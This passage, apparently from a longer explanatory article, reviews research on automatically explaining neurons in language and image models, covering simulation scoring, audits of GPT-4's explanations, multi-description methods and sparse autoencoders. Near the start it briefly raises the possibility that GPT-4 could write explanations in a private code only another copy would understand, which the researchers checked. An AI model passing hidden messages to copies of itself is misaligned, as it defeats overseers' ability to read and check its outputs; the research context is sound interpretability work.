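2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the explanation and some new text. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token without seeing the real values.
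3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the explanation's score. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if the predictions are useless.

The simulator tests whether an explanation helps predict activations, which a label that only sounds good shouldn't do. In principle, GPT-4 could write explanations in a private code that only another copy of GPT-4 would understand. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people also preferred the explanations with high scores. Oikarinen and Weng worry that if the same model writes the explanation and simulates the neuron, it may misunderstand a concept in the same way both times, and the explanation will still score well. They recommend using two different models.

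Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any examples of a given neuron firing. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random text. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the mixture, which is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and the mixed score tests the method as if that problem were already solved. This makes the score most lenient for neurons with several facets, where a misleading explanation is most likely.

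OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent many distinct concepts, and others a single concept that people have no word for. A low score is consistent with either possibility, so it is not evidence that a neuron's facets are unrelated.

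Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. This procedure changes the direction to suit the explanation. A high score is evidence that the layer contains a direction that roughly follows the concept, but the model may not use that direction.

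### One description for several facets

GPT-4 had to write a single explanation for each neuron. If a neuron has two facets, GPT-4 can mention only one, list both, or find a broader phrase that covers them. One of its explanations, "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots", combines a list with a broader phrase, so it can be read as a union explanation (Linux and robots) or a unifying one (technology). It fits whether or not the neuron fires for "printer", because "technology" covers printers and "specifically" can be read as excluding them.

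In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) criticize this kind of wording because it is unclear whether it predicts firing for the rest of the general concept. They also found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the explanations. "Mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Bills and colleagues had already noticed the problem, and credit their teammate Leo Gao with first seeing that the explanations were "overly broad".

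One description can work well when there is one concept to describe. Atkinson and Feucht summarize a test of a similar method, SASC, on artificial units that each measured how close a text was to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered the phrase for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when the researchers restricted the text or added a lot of noise. The text came from the same dataset as the phrases, which probably helped. The test suggests that language models can often name a unit's concept when it has only one, but it can't show whether they would notice that a unit has no single concept.

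### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues audited 300 explanations chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. These came from the 0.6% of neurons with the highest scores, so the sample favoured the method. The researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires for everything that fits the description and for nothing else.

To find explanations that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each one and put them into sentences. If the explanation was right, the neuron would fire for all of them. To find explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for words that did fire the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

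Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that on average about a third of the words that fit an explanation did not fire its neuron. Recall averaged 0.50, meaning that on average half of the words that fired a neuron did not fit its explanation. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons.

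Their examples include these errors:

| GPT-4's explanation | Fits, and the neuron fires | Fits, but the neuron is quiet | Doesn't fit, but the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Color-related words | "violet" | "magenta" | In a sentence about opening a bakery |
| Technology, specifically Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" | In a sentence about a restraining order |

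The neuron in the last row did not fire for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, even though Linux is one of the few things its explanation lists.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 explanations had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The result is good evidence that the score can't identify the better of two high-scoring explanations, but the score could still separate good explanations from very bad ones.

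The recall figure may be a little unfair to the explanations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI claimed only that these explanations covered most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Some weak activations may be interference from other features. This objection doesn't apply to precision. With a higher threshold, the neuron would have counted as firing on the same number of fitting words or fewer, so precision would have been no higher.

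Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This suggests that claims about a shared cue are somewhat safer than claims about a concept, at least among explanations that already score well.

### Missing facets and missed connections

When a neuron fired for inputs outside its explanation, those inputs were usually unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 had described one facet of a polysemantic neuron and left out another.

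In other cases, GPT-4 seems to have missed a connection. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to fire for days that didn't follow "on". The preceding word predicts this behaviour better than the label does.

Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences in which the pandemic had a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, or winning the lottery was a "minor" or a "major" turning point. The neuron responded about equally to both sentences in each pair. They inspected 100 explanations for this type of error and found at least six cases involving opposites.

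The audit rightly counts "drastic" as an error in the explanation. But the neuron's responses to "negligible" and "drastic" are related, since both words describe the size of a change, so the remedy here might be a broader unifying explanation rather than a list. The pairs don't establish that broader explanation, because only the adjective changed, and a neuron that responds to any adjective in "had a ... impact" would give the same result. Testing "surprising" or "local" in the same place would help to distinguish the two explanations.

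### Half wrong, with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a poor explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is scored on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. All five top excerpts contain "2000", so the simulator correctly predicts that the neuron will fire there. If none of the ten excerpts contains "2001", every prediction is right and the score is 1.

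The mistake can show up only if "2001" appears. If it occurs in a share p of all excerpts, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. For a word that occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. The real chance would be somewhat higher because the top excerpts might also expose the mistake. Text that mentions 2000 often mentions 2001 too.

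Even then, the explanation would probably keep a high score. Suppose that each excerpt has 50 tokens, that each year appears once as a single token, and that activations are either 0 or 1. The correlation falls only to 0.91 if one random excerpt contains "2001", to 0.84 if two do, and to 0.79 if three do. So "2001" would have to appear in three of the five random excerpts for the explanation to fall below the 0.8 required for the audit.

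The audit's test would easily catch the mistake. Half of the phrases that fit the explanation would contain "2001", so precision would be 0.50. Recall would be 1, because everything that activates the neuron fits the explanation. F1 would be 0.67, above the average for the 300 real explanations.

Testing an explanation on random text can also fail to reveal a facet that the explanation leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires for mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither. On those samples, an explanation that mentions only Socrates would pass the test, and so would one that claims the unit responds to ancient Greece.

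Researchers still use simulation scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes them among its four measures, with Gemini Flash as the simulator, and concludes that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline dominate the variation in scores. A small difference between two published scores may therefore reflect those choices more than how well anyone understands the units.

### Swapping one activation for another

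A neuron could fire for every year in a text without affecting what the model does with the year. Huang and colleagues tested for such effects with interchange interventions, which replace an activation on one input with the activation from another. They illustrate the idea with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron that supposedly represents years:

1. Run "The year after 2000 is" through the model and record the neuron's activation.
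2. Run "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded activation and leave everything else to run as usual.
3. Look at the next word. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", changing the neuron did not change the answer.

They ran tests of this kind for several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. The main set of concepts covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. In the tests, GPT-2 XL had to convert miles to kilometres, put a verb into the past tense, or name a country's capital. For each prompt template, they checked that the model normally gave the right answers, then tried 256 pairs of inputs.

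They swapped groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of the neurons to all of them. They chose the neurons at random, by taking those with the best-scoring GPT-4 explanations for the concept, or by taking those whose activations were high on words for the concept and low on other words in the prompts.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as random neurons. For numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but far less than neurons chosen by their activations. Activations were a better guide to which neurons mattered. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

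One objection is that the test demands too much. If a neuron fires equally for every year, swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 changes nothing, even if "years" describes it perfectly. The neuron might pass on to later layers that the word is a year, but not which year. But the neurons chosen by their activations also had to respond to the concept in general, and swapping their activations did change the answers. This weakens the objection, although Huang and colleagues chose those neurons using the test prompts, which gave the neurons an advantage.

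Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Single neurons may still have an effect, because the study looked only at the model's most likely next word. If an intervention lowered the probability of "2024" from 90% to 70%, they would have recorded no change. A concept may also be spread over hundreds of neurons, each contributing a little.

Bills and colleagues had proposed a more sensitive measure, called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The score is

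1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. The score is a ratio of two changes, so it can work for neurons with small effects, but it doesn't show how large those effects are. It also takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

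### Allowing several descriptions

If one description is too few for many neurons, an obvious solution is to allow more, but deciding how many is difficult. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* always uses five. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and uses a language model to turn each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sorts the excerpts into five clusters by similarity, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts.

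To test a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these texts with those on 1,000 other texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more strongly than another text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One, from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
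| Five from PRISM, average | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Five from PRISM, best only | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The earlier descriptions for GPT-2 XL came from the method of Bills and colleagues, and those for Llama came from a different one. A typical PRISM description was no better than a single description from either method. The gain came from taking the best of PRISM's five descriptions, which gave it more chances to do well. With only ten fitting texts per description, the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61 by luck. Luck probably can't explain all of the rise to 0.85, but a fairer comparison would give the earlier method five attempts too. For features from sparse autoencoders, even PRISM's best description did no better than the earlier method.

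These figures measure whether text that fits a description fires the neuron. They don't measure recall, meaning whether the five descriptions together cover everything that fires it, even though low recall was the biggest weakness Huang and colleagues' audit found. *PRISM* acknowledges that a fixed number of clusters may leave out important concepts. Using more clusters improved the best description but made the average worse, because it split coherent patterns.

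PRISM also estimates how polysemantic a neuron is by comparing the embeddings of its five descriptions. Seven people rated eight units, and their ratings broadly matched its estimates. But people can overlook an unfamiliar connection between descriptions, and embeddings can fail to reflect it. Descriptions such as "microphone mesh" and "hummingbird feathers" would look unrelated, even though the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to both for the same reason.

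*NeuronScope* lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions. An algorithm then groups conditions with similar meanings, and each group counts as one facet. The method found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 facets per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models. Because the algorithm groups GPT-4o's conditions rather than the text that activates the neuron, the count partly depends on what GPT-4o happened to write.

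NeuronScope then rewrites each description up to five times, keeping versions that predict the neuron's activations better. This raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same method without rewriting, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one layer of Llama. Both setups used the same number of descriptions, so the gain is evidence that rewriting helps but doesn't show whether allowing several descriptions does.

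One NeuronScope case shows how extra descriptions can obscure what a neuron's inputs may have in common. An earlier method had described a Llama neuron as firing for certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. All six are university towns. NeuronScope gives the neuron three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Rolla fits all three, so they aren't separate facets. "American university towns" would be a unifying explanation, and a researcher could test it by comparing the neuron's response to Ames, Iowa, with its response to a similar town that has no university.

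Another neuron received six descriptions, all about computer code. Three involve comments or the "#" symbol that often starts one, so they overlap heavily. One also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly braces. NeuronScope appears to use those braces to mark the activating words in the text it shows GPT-4o, so part of this "facet" may describe the highlighting.

In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues apply clustering to image networks and choose the number of clusters for each neuron automatically. This lets them compare polysemanticity across different kinds of network without deciding in advance how many concepts a neuron should have. Any automatic choice still needs a rule for how similar two inputs must be to share a cluster, and a different rule can give a different number of clusters.

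In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) test competing explanations against each other instead. For each candidate, their system writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 closely matched prompts that should not. If two quite different explanations do about equally well, the system labels the unit polysemantic and reports both. This tests explanations much more directly than clustering does, though a tie can also mean that none of the candidates is good.

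They report that a revised explanation beat the original for 64% to 83% of units, depending on the language model. But the original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five explanations were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time, so the win rates alone are weak evidence that revising helped.

### Do language models look for confirmation?

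In the basic method of Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 explains a neuron from text the researchers chose. They also had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. Newer systems design more of their own tests, so it matters whether they choose tests that could prove their explanations wrong.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task, with various hidden rules and up to 45 turns. They calculated the ratio of tests that conflicted with a model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. Among Wason's students, this ratio was 1.79 for those whose first announcement was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. For the language models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly ran tests that agreed with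 its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to discover more of the rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on research with people. In one, they told the model to construct a test opposite to its previous one in some respect. In the other, they used the "DAX" and "MED" version of the task, in which the model looks for two complementary rules. Among models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the opposites prompt and 57% with the DAX and MED prompt. Among models that answer directly, the opposites prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the DAX and MED prompt lowered it to 13%.

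Longer reasoning didn't by itself reduce the bias. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the tasks instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can therefore get better at finding rules while testing its guesses less critically.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used a task closer to labelling a neuron. A model saw three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and had to find the category that covered them by testing other sets of three. The answer here was "animals", but the examples suggested something narrower because they were all vertebrates. Most models that don't reason at length used between 66% and 82% of their tests to confirm their current guess. GPT-5.2-Chat used only 27% of its tests this way and solved 75% of the games, the highest rate of the 12 models. Models that ran more confirming tests tended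 to give fewer correct answers (a rank correlation of −0.78).

Models also proposed superficial patterns, such as that all the items began with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of the games it failed. Superficial guesses may have contributed to these failures, but failed games also tend to last longer, which leaves more time for such guesses after more plausible ones have been ruled out.

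Both benchmarks mostly used rules that were broader than a model's first guess. Unifying explanations of neurons are more likely to be too broad, so a habit of positive testing should do less harm when a model explains neurons.

Some direct evidence of confirmation bias also comes from MAIA, an MIT agent that studies units in image networks by generating and editing pictures. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis and sometimes draws conclusions too early, from very little evidence. To reduce the bias, the researchers had a separate copy of the language model summarize the results. This is sensible, but MAIA still chooses the experiments, so it can still leave out pictures that would count against its hypothesis.

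*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a check after the agent reaches a conclusion. The agent scores its explanation on new images and starts another round of experiments if the explanation fails. In one example, the agent concluded that a model favoured corporate settings. When some corporate images got low scores and some non-corporate images got high ones, the agent went back to test different explanations.

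## Splitting a neuron into parts with sparse autoencoders

A better description has limited value when several features share a neuron. Researchers can instead split the neuron into parts and describe each one. They do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with its activation, is an SAE feature. Training an SAE requires no labels or guesses about what the neurons mean, so a researcher's preferred explanation can't influence the split, though it can still influence how they name the features.

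### How an SAE takes a neuron apart

Let x be the list of activations in a layer for one input. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a table of weights, and b and c are constants. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which has length 1. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the average of

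‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The other term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one input, and λ sets its strength. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

Every direction has one entry per neuron, so the decoder also breaks down each neuron's activation by feature. Suppose an SAE trained on the layer containing 4e:55 had a cat-face feature with an entry of 0.5 for that neuron and a car-front feature with an entry of 0.4. If a picture activated the cat-face feature at 6, the feature would add 3 to the neuron's activation, and if a picture activated the car-front feature at 5, that feature would add 2.

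That breakdown would support the union account, which predicts separate features for cats and cars. If the neuron represented sleekness, we would hope to find a single feature that explains its firing on cats, cars and snakes. If it detected a shared cue, such as two bright spots, there should also be a single feature, but it should fire for that cue on any object, including an owl's face.

### A neuron for foreign languages

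In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

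Anyone studying the neurons would probably have missed the Arabic script feature. When Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron, they found only one example in Arabic script. Neuron 489, whose activity followed the feature most closely, fires for a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a "small sliver". The feature is spread across many neurons, and its vector has entries of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them.

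Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because they rarely appear together. But the single concept "text that isn't in English" would also cover most of what neuron 489 responds to. The Arabic feature doesn't rule this out. Arabic could be a small part of the neuron's activity simply because there is so little Arabic in the data. A more informative test would compare the share of Arabic tokens that activate the neuron with the shares for Russian, Korean and a language as rare as Welsh. If the shares were similar, the neuron would seem to detect non-English text in general, even though the SAE has a separate feature for Arabic.

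### Do people find the parts easier to understand?

Bricken and colleagues compared typical features with typical neurons. One of them rated both without knowing which was which, based on how confident he or she was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the unit's effect on the model's next word. To avoid relying on top-activating examples, the team divided each unit's activations into 11 intervals from zero to the maximum and rated intervals separately.

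The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't come up with a hypothesis. In the BERT study, by contrast, annotators usually found a pattern. The models and tasks differed, but part of the reason may be that inventing a concept is harder when the examples come from the whole range of activations.

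The gap is large, but the evidence is limited. The only rater had an interest in the result and may sometimes have guessed which units were features, since features fire more rarely. The 412 ratings average about two and a half per unit, so they aren't 412 independent observations. The model studied was also tiny. A larger test using Claude gave some support. Claude was given a unit's explanation and had to identify which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

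Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026). They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. The task was much the same as the one Zimmermann and colleagues used. Participants saw nine strongly activating images and nine contrast images for a unit, and chose between two new images. Each unit was either a neuron or a direction from a learned dictionary.

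| Experiment | Dictionary directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with similar contrast images | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with similar contrast images | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The choice of contrast images matters because a poor choice can let people pick the right image without seeing the pattern. For example, if only the contrast images show monkeys, people can simply reject the new image with a monkey in it. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrast images from the same or related categories, which nearly doubled the gap in ResNet50. They think this control worked only partly.

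Guessing would give 50%, so people did well on neurons too. In the controlled ResNet50 experiment, if people always answered correctly when they recognized the pattern and guessed otherwise, they recognized it in about 52% of the neuron trials and 70% of the dictionary trials. But people can recognize a pattern without having a unifying concept. Someone who sees five cats and four cars can match a new cat to the cats without knowing what cats and cars have in common. People's good scores on neurons are therefore compatible with all three accounts.

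Colin and colleagues also built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorization instead of SAEs. This method approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. They consider it more stable than SAEs, and it can't produce directions with negative entries, which make little sense for a layer whose activations are never negative.

For each neuron, they took its 300 top-activating images, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often strongest. People therefore saw one piece of each neuron's activity and never judged whether the other nine were related to it. This is good evidence that a piece is usually easier to recognize than the whole, but the same would be true of a neuron that responds only to dog heads if one of its pieces were "dog heads facing left".

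### Splitting neurons in image networks

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network that contains 4e:55. One neuron in those layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mostly split it into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. The third feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-orientation features rose.

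Another neuron, which earlier researchers could not categorize, split into features for changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrast and more complex patterns of stripes. Someone might describe all of these as kinds of local contrast. A third neuron responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, and the SAE appeared to split it into two plainly related features, a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic test, and they don't include 4e:55.

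Researchers can also split a neuron by looking at what feeds it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron and calculated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed on each image. The contribution of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is its activation, A is the activation of the neuron under study, and ∂A/∂Aᵢ is how fast A changes with Aᵢ. They then sorted the images into two groups with similar contributions and treated each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

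This can avoid a problem with grouping images by all of a layer's activations, which also reflect things the neuron ignores. For example, one neuron in their study responds to vegetation on the horizon. The images that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make the layer's activations differ even though the neuron is responding to the same thing.

PURE cleanly separated the ResNet50 neuron that fires for lipstick and wild boars. It also split a neuron into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge are related. The method produces two groups because they asked for two, so it would presumably also split InceptionV1's dog-head detector into its left-facing and right-facing pathways. Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups by how similar an image model found the pictures in them, which measures whether the groups look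 different but doesn't test whether a concept connects them.

Other methods may find a neuron's parts better than an SAE does. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared several methods on one layer of a ResNet50. Directions from k-means clustering, which groups similar activations, scored higher than both neurons and SAE features on an automated measure of how similar a unit's top images look.

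### Why an SAE also splits real concepts

Suppose that a network represents any cat with a cat direction at strength 0.8, plus a direction for the breed at strength 0.6. All these directions are at right angles. A tabby is then 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × tabby, which has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and a Siamese is 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × Siamese. The network has a cat concept by construction, and an SAE could represent the animals in two ways:

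| Dictionary | Features active for a tabby | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, tabby marking, Siamese marking | Cat (0.8), tabby marking (0.6) | 1.4 |
| Whole tabby, whole Siamese | Whole tabby (1.0) | 1.0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty and uses one fewer feature. Training therefore favours the second, and the SAE learns no cat feature. A researcher could look at a neuron that detects cats, find separate features for tabbies and Siamese cats, and wrongly conclude that the neuron has no unifying concept.

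The same arithmetic applies to any inputs with something in common. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a split is not evidence that the network lacks the broader concept. It also shows that wider SAEs keep refining their categories. Gorton's leftover double-curve feature should shrink under a stronger penalty whether or not the two curves belong together.

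Bricken and colleagues saw this happen to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 features had one feature for it, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters within base64 and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. All its top examples contained base64 that decodes to ordinary text. Someone who didn't know how to decode base64 might have dismissed that feature as meaningless.

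An SAE can also split a single continuous property into many features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which one property varied around a circle, as the direction of the wind does. The SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle with features that each covered a small arc. A neuron that responded to wind from anywhere in the west might then appear to combine a dozen separate features.

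Splitting may have a limit, at least in simple networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied a network with 64 neurons that solved three small puzzles, so the number of meaningful features was bounded. As the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons, the count of features levelled off if the penalty was strong enough but kept growing if it was weak. A researcher could look for the same levelling-off in a real layer. But a real layer may contain many more levels of categories and subcategories than three puzzles do, so the count could level off only after each breed of cat has its own feature.

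The parts an SAE finds may not be basic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025), an SAE trained on another SAE's directions often broke features of the larger dictionary into combinations of features from a smaller one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Einstein, which breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Einstein is an excellent unifying explanation for these three parts, which look unrelated as a list.

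Leask also describes a way to tell whether a feature in a large SAE is new or a finer version of one in a smaller SAE. The method inserts features from the large SAE into the small one. Some improve the small SAE's performance, so they carry information it lacked. Others can only replace features it already has. If the letter, digit and text features for base64 can together replace a single feature in a smaller SAE, they are probably subdivisions of one concept.

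### Features with holes in them

SAEs can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Chanin and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, that fire for words with a particular first letter. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it didn't fire for "short". A feature specific to "short" fired instead.

They call this feature absorption, and it happens for much the same reason as the missing cat feature. "Short" always starts with S, so the SAE can include a little of the S direction in the "short" feature and leave the general S feature off, which means one feature is active instead of two. The "short" feature contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the general feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of it overall. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short"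 feature, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

They confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several features absorb the general one together. The Arabic feature similarly failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-" where another Arabic feature fired.

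This weakens a test that works well on neurons. If 4e:55 didn't fire for snakes, that would be evidence against the sleekness explanation. But an SAE feature labelled "sleek things" might not fire for snakes because a separate snake feature has absorbed the sleekness. *SAEBench* gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that might fire for 95% of the words it should and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason. Before rejecting the "sleek things" label, a researcher should check which features do fire for snakes, and whether their directions contain some of the "sleek" direction.

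### Different runs, different parts

An SAE starts training from random weights, and the starting point affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set these weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. The paired SAEs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000.

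Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. SAEs with the penalty on activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Many unshared features still had convincing labels. One fired for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying text that activated the feature. The closest counterpart in the other SAE was labeled "a single character or a small group of characters embedded within a larger word", which scored 0.56. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

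Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than the earlier figures, but the model and dictionary size were different, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, so the average describes few individual features.

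Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in the explanations of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in those of 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. If an SAE splits a neuron into fragments of words, it would be wise to train another SAE before accepting that the neuron responds to those fragments.

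Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in one run, taken together, cover much the same region of the layer's space as those in another, so they aren't just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using grid lines that run in different directions. When an autoencoder splits a neuron into parts, the region those parts cover may therefore be a fact about the network even if the particular parts are not.

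### Good labels from bad dictionaries

Heap and colleagues got good labels even for features from language models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried a similar control, shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, with a more encouraging result. Many features from the shuffled model fired for a single token, such as "file", and they couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest.

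Model size may explain much of the difference. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. A label that covers many different words is therefore harder to get from a random network than one that names a single word, which is somewhat reassuring for unifying explanations.

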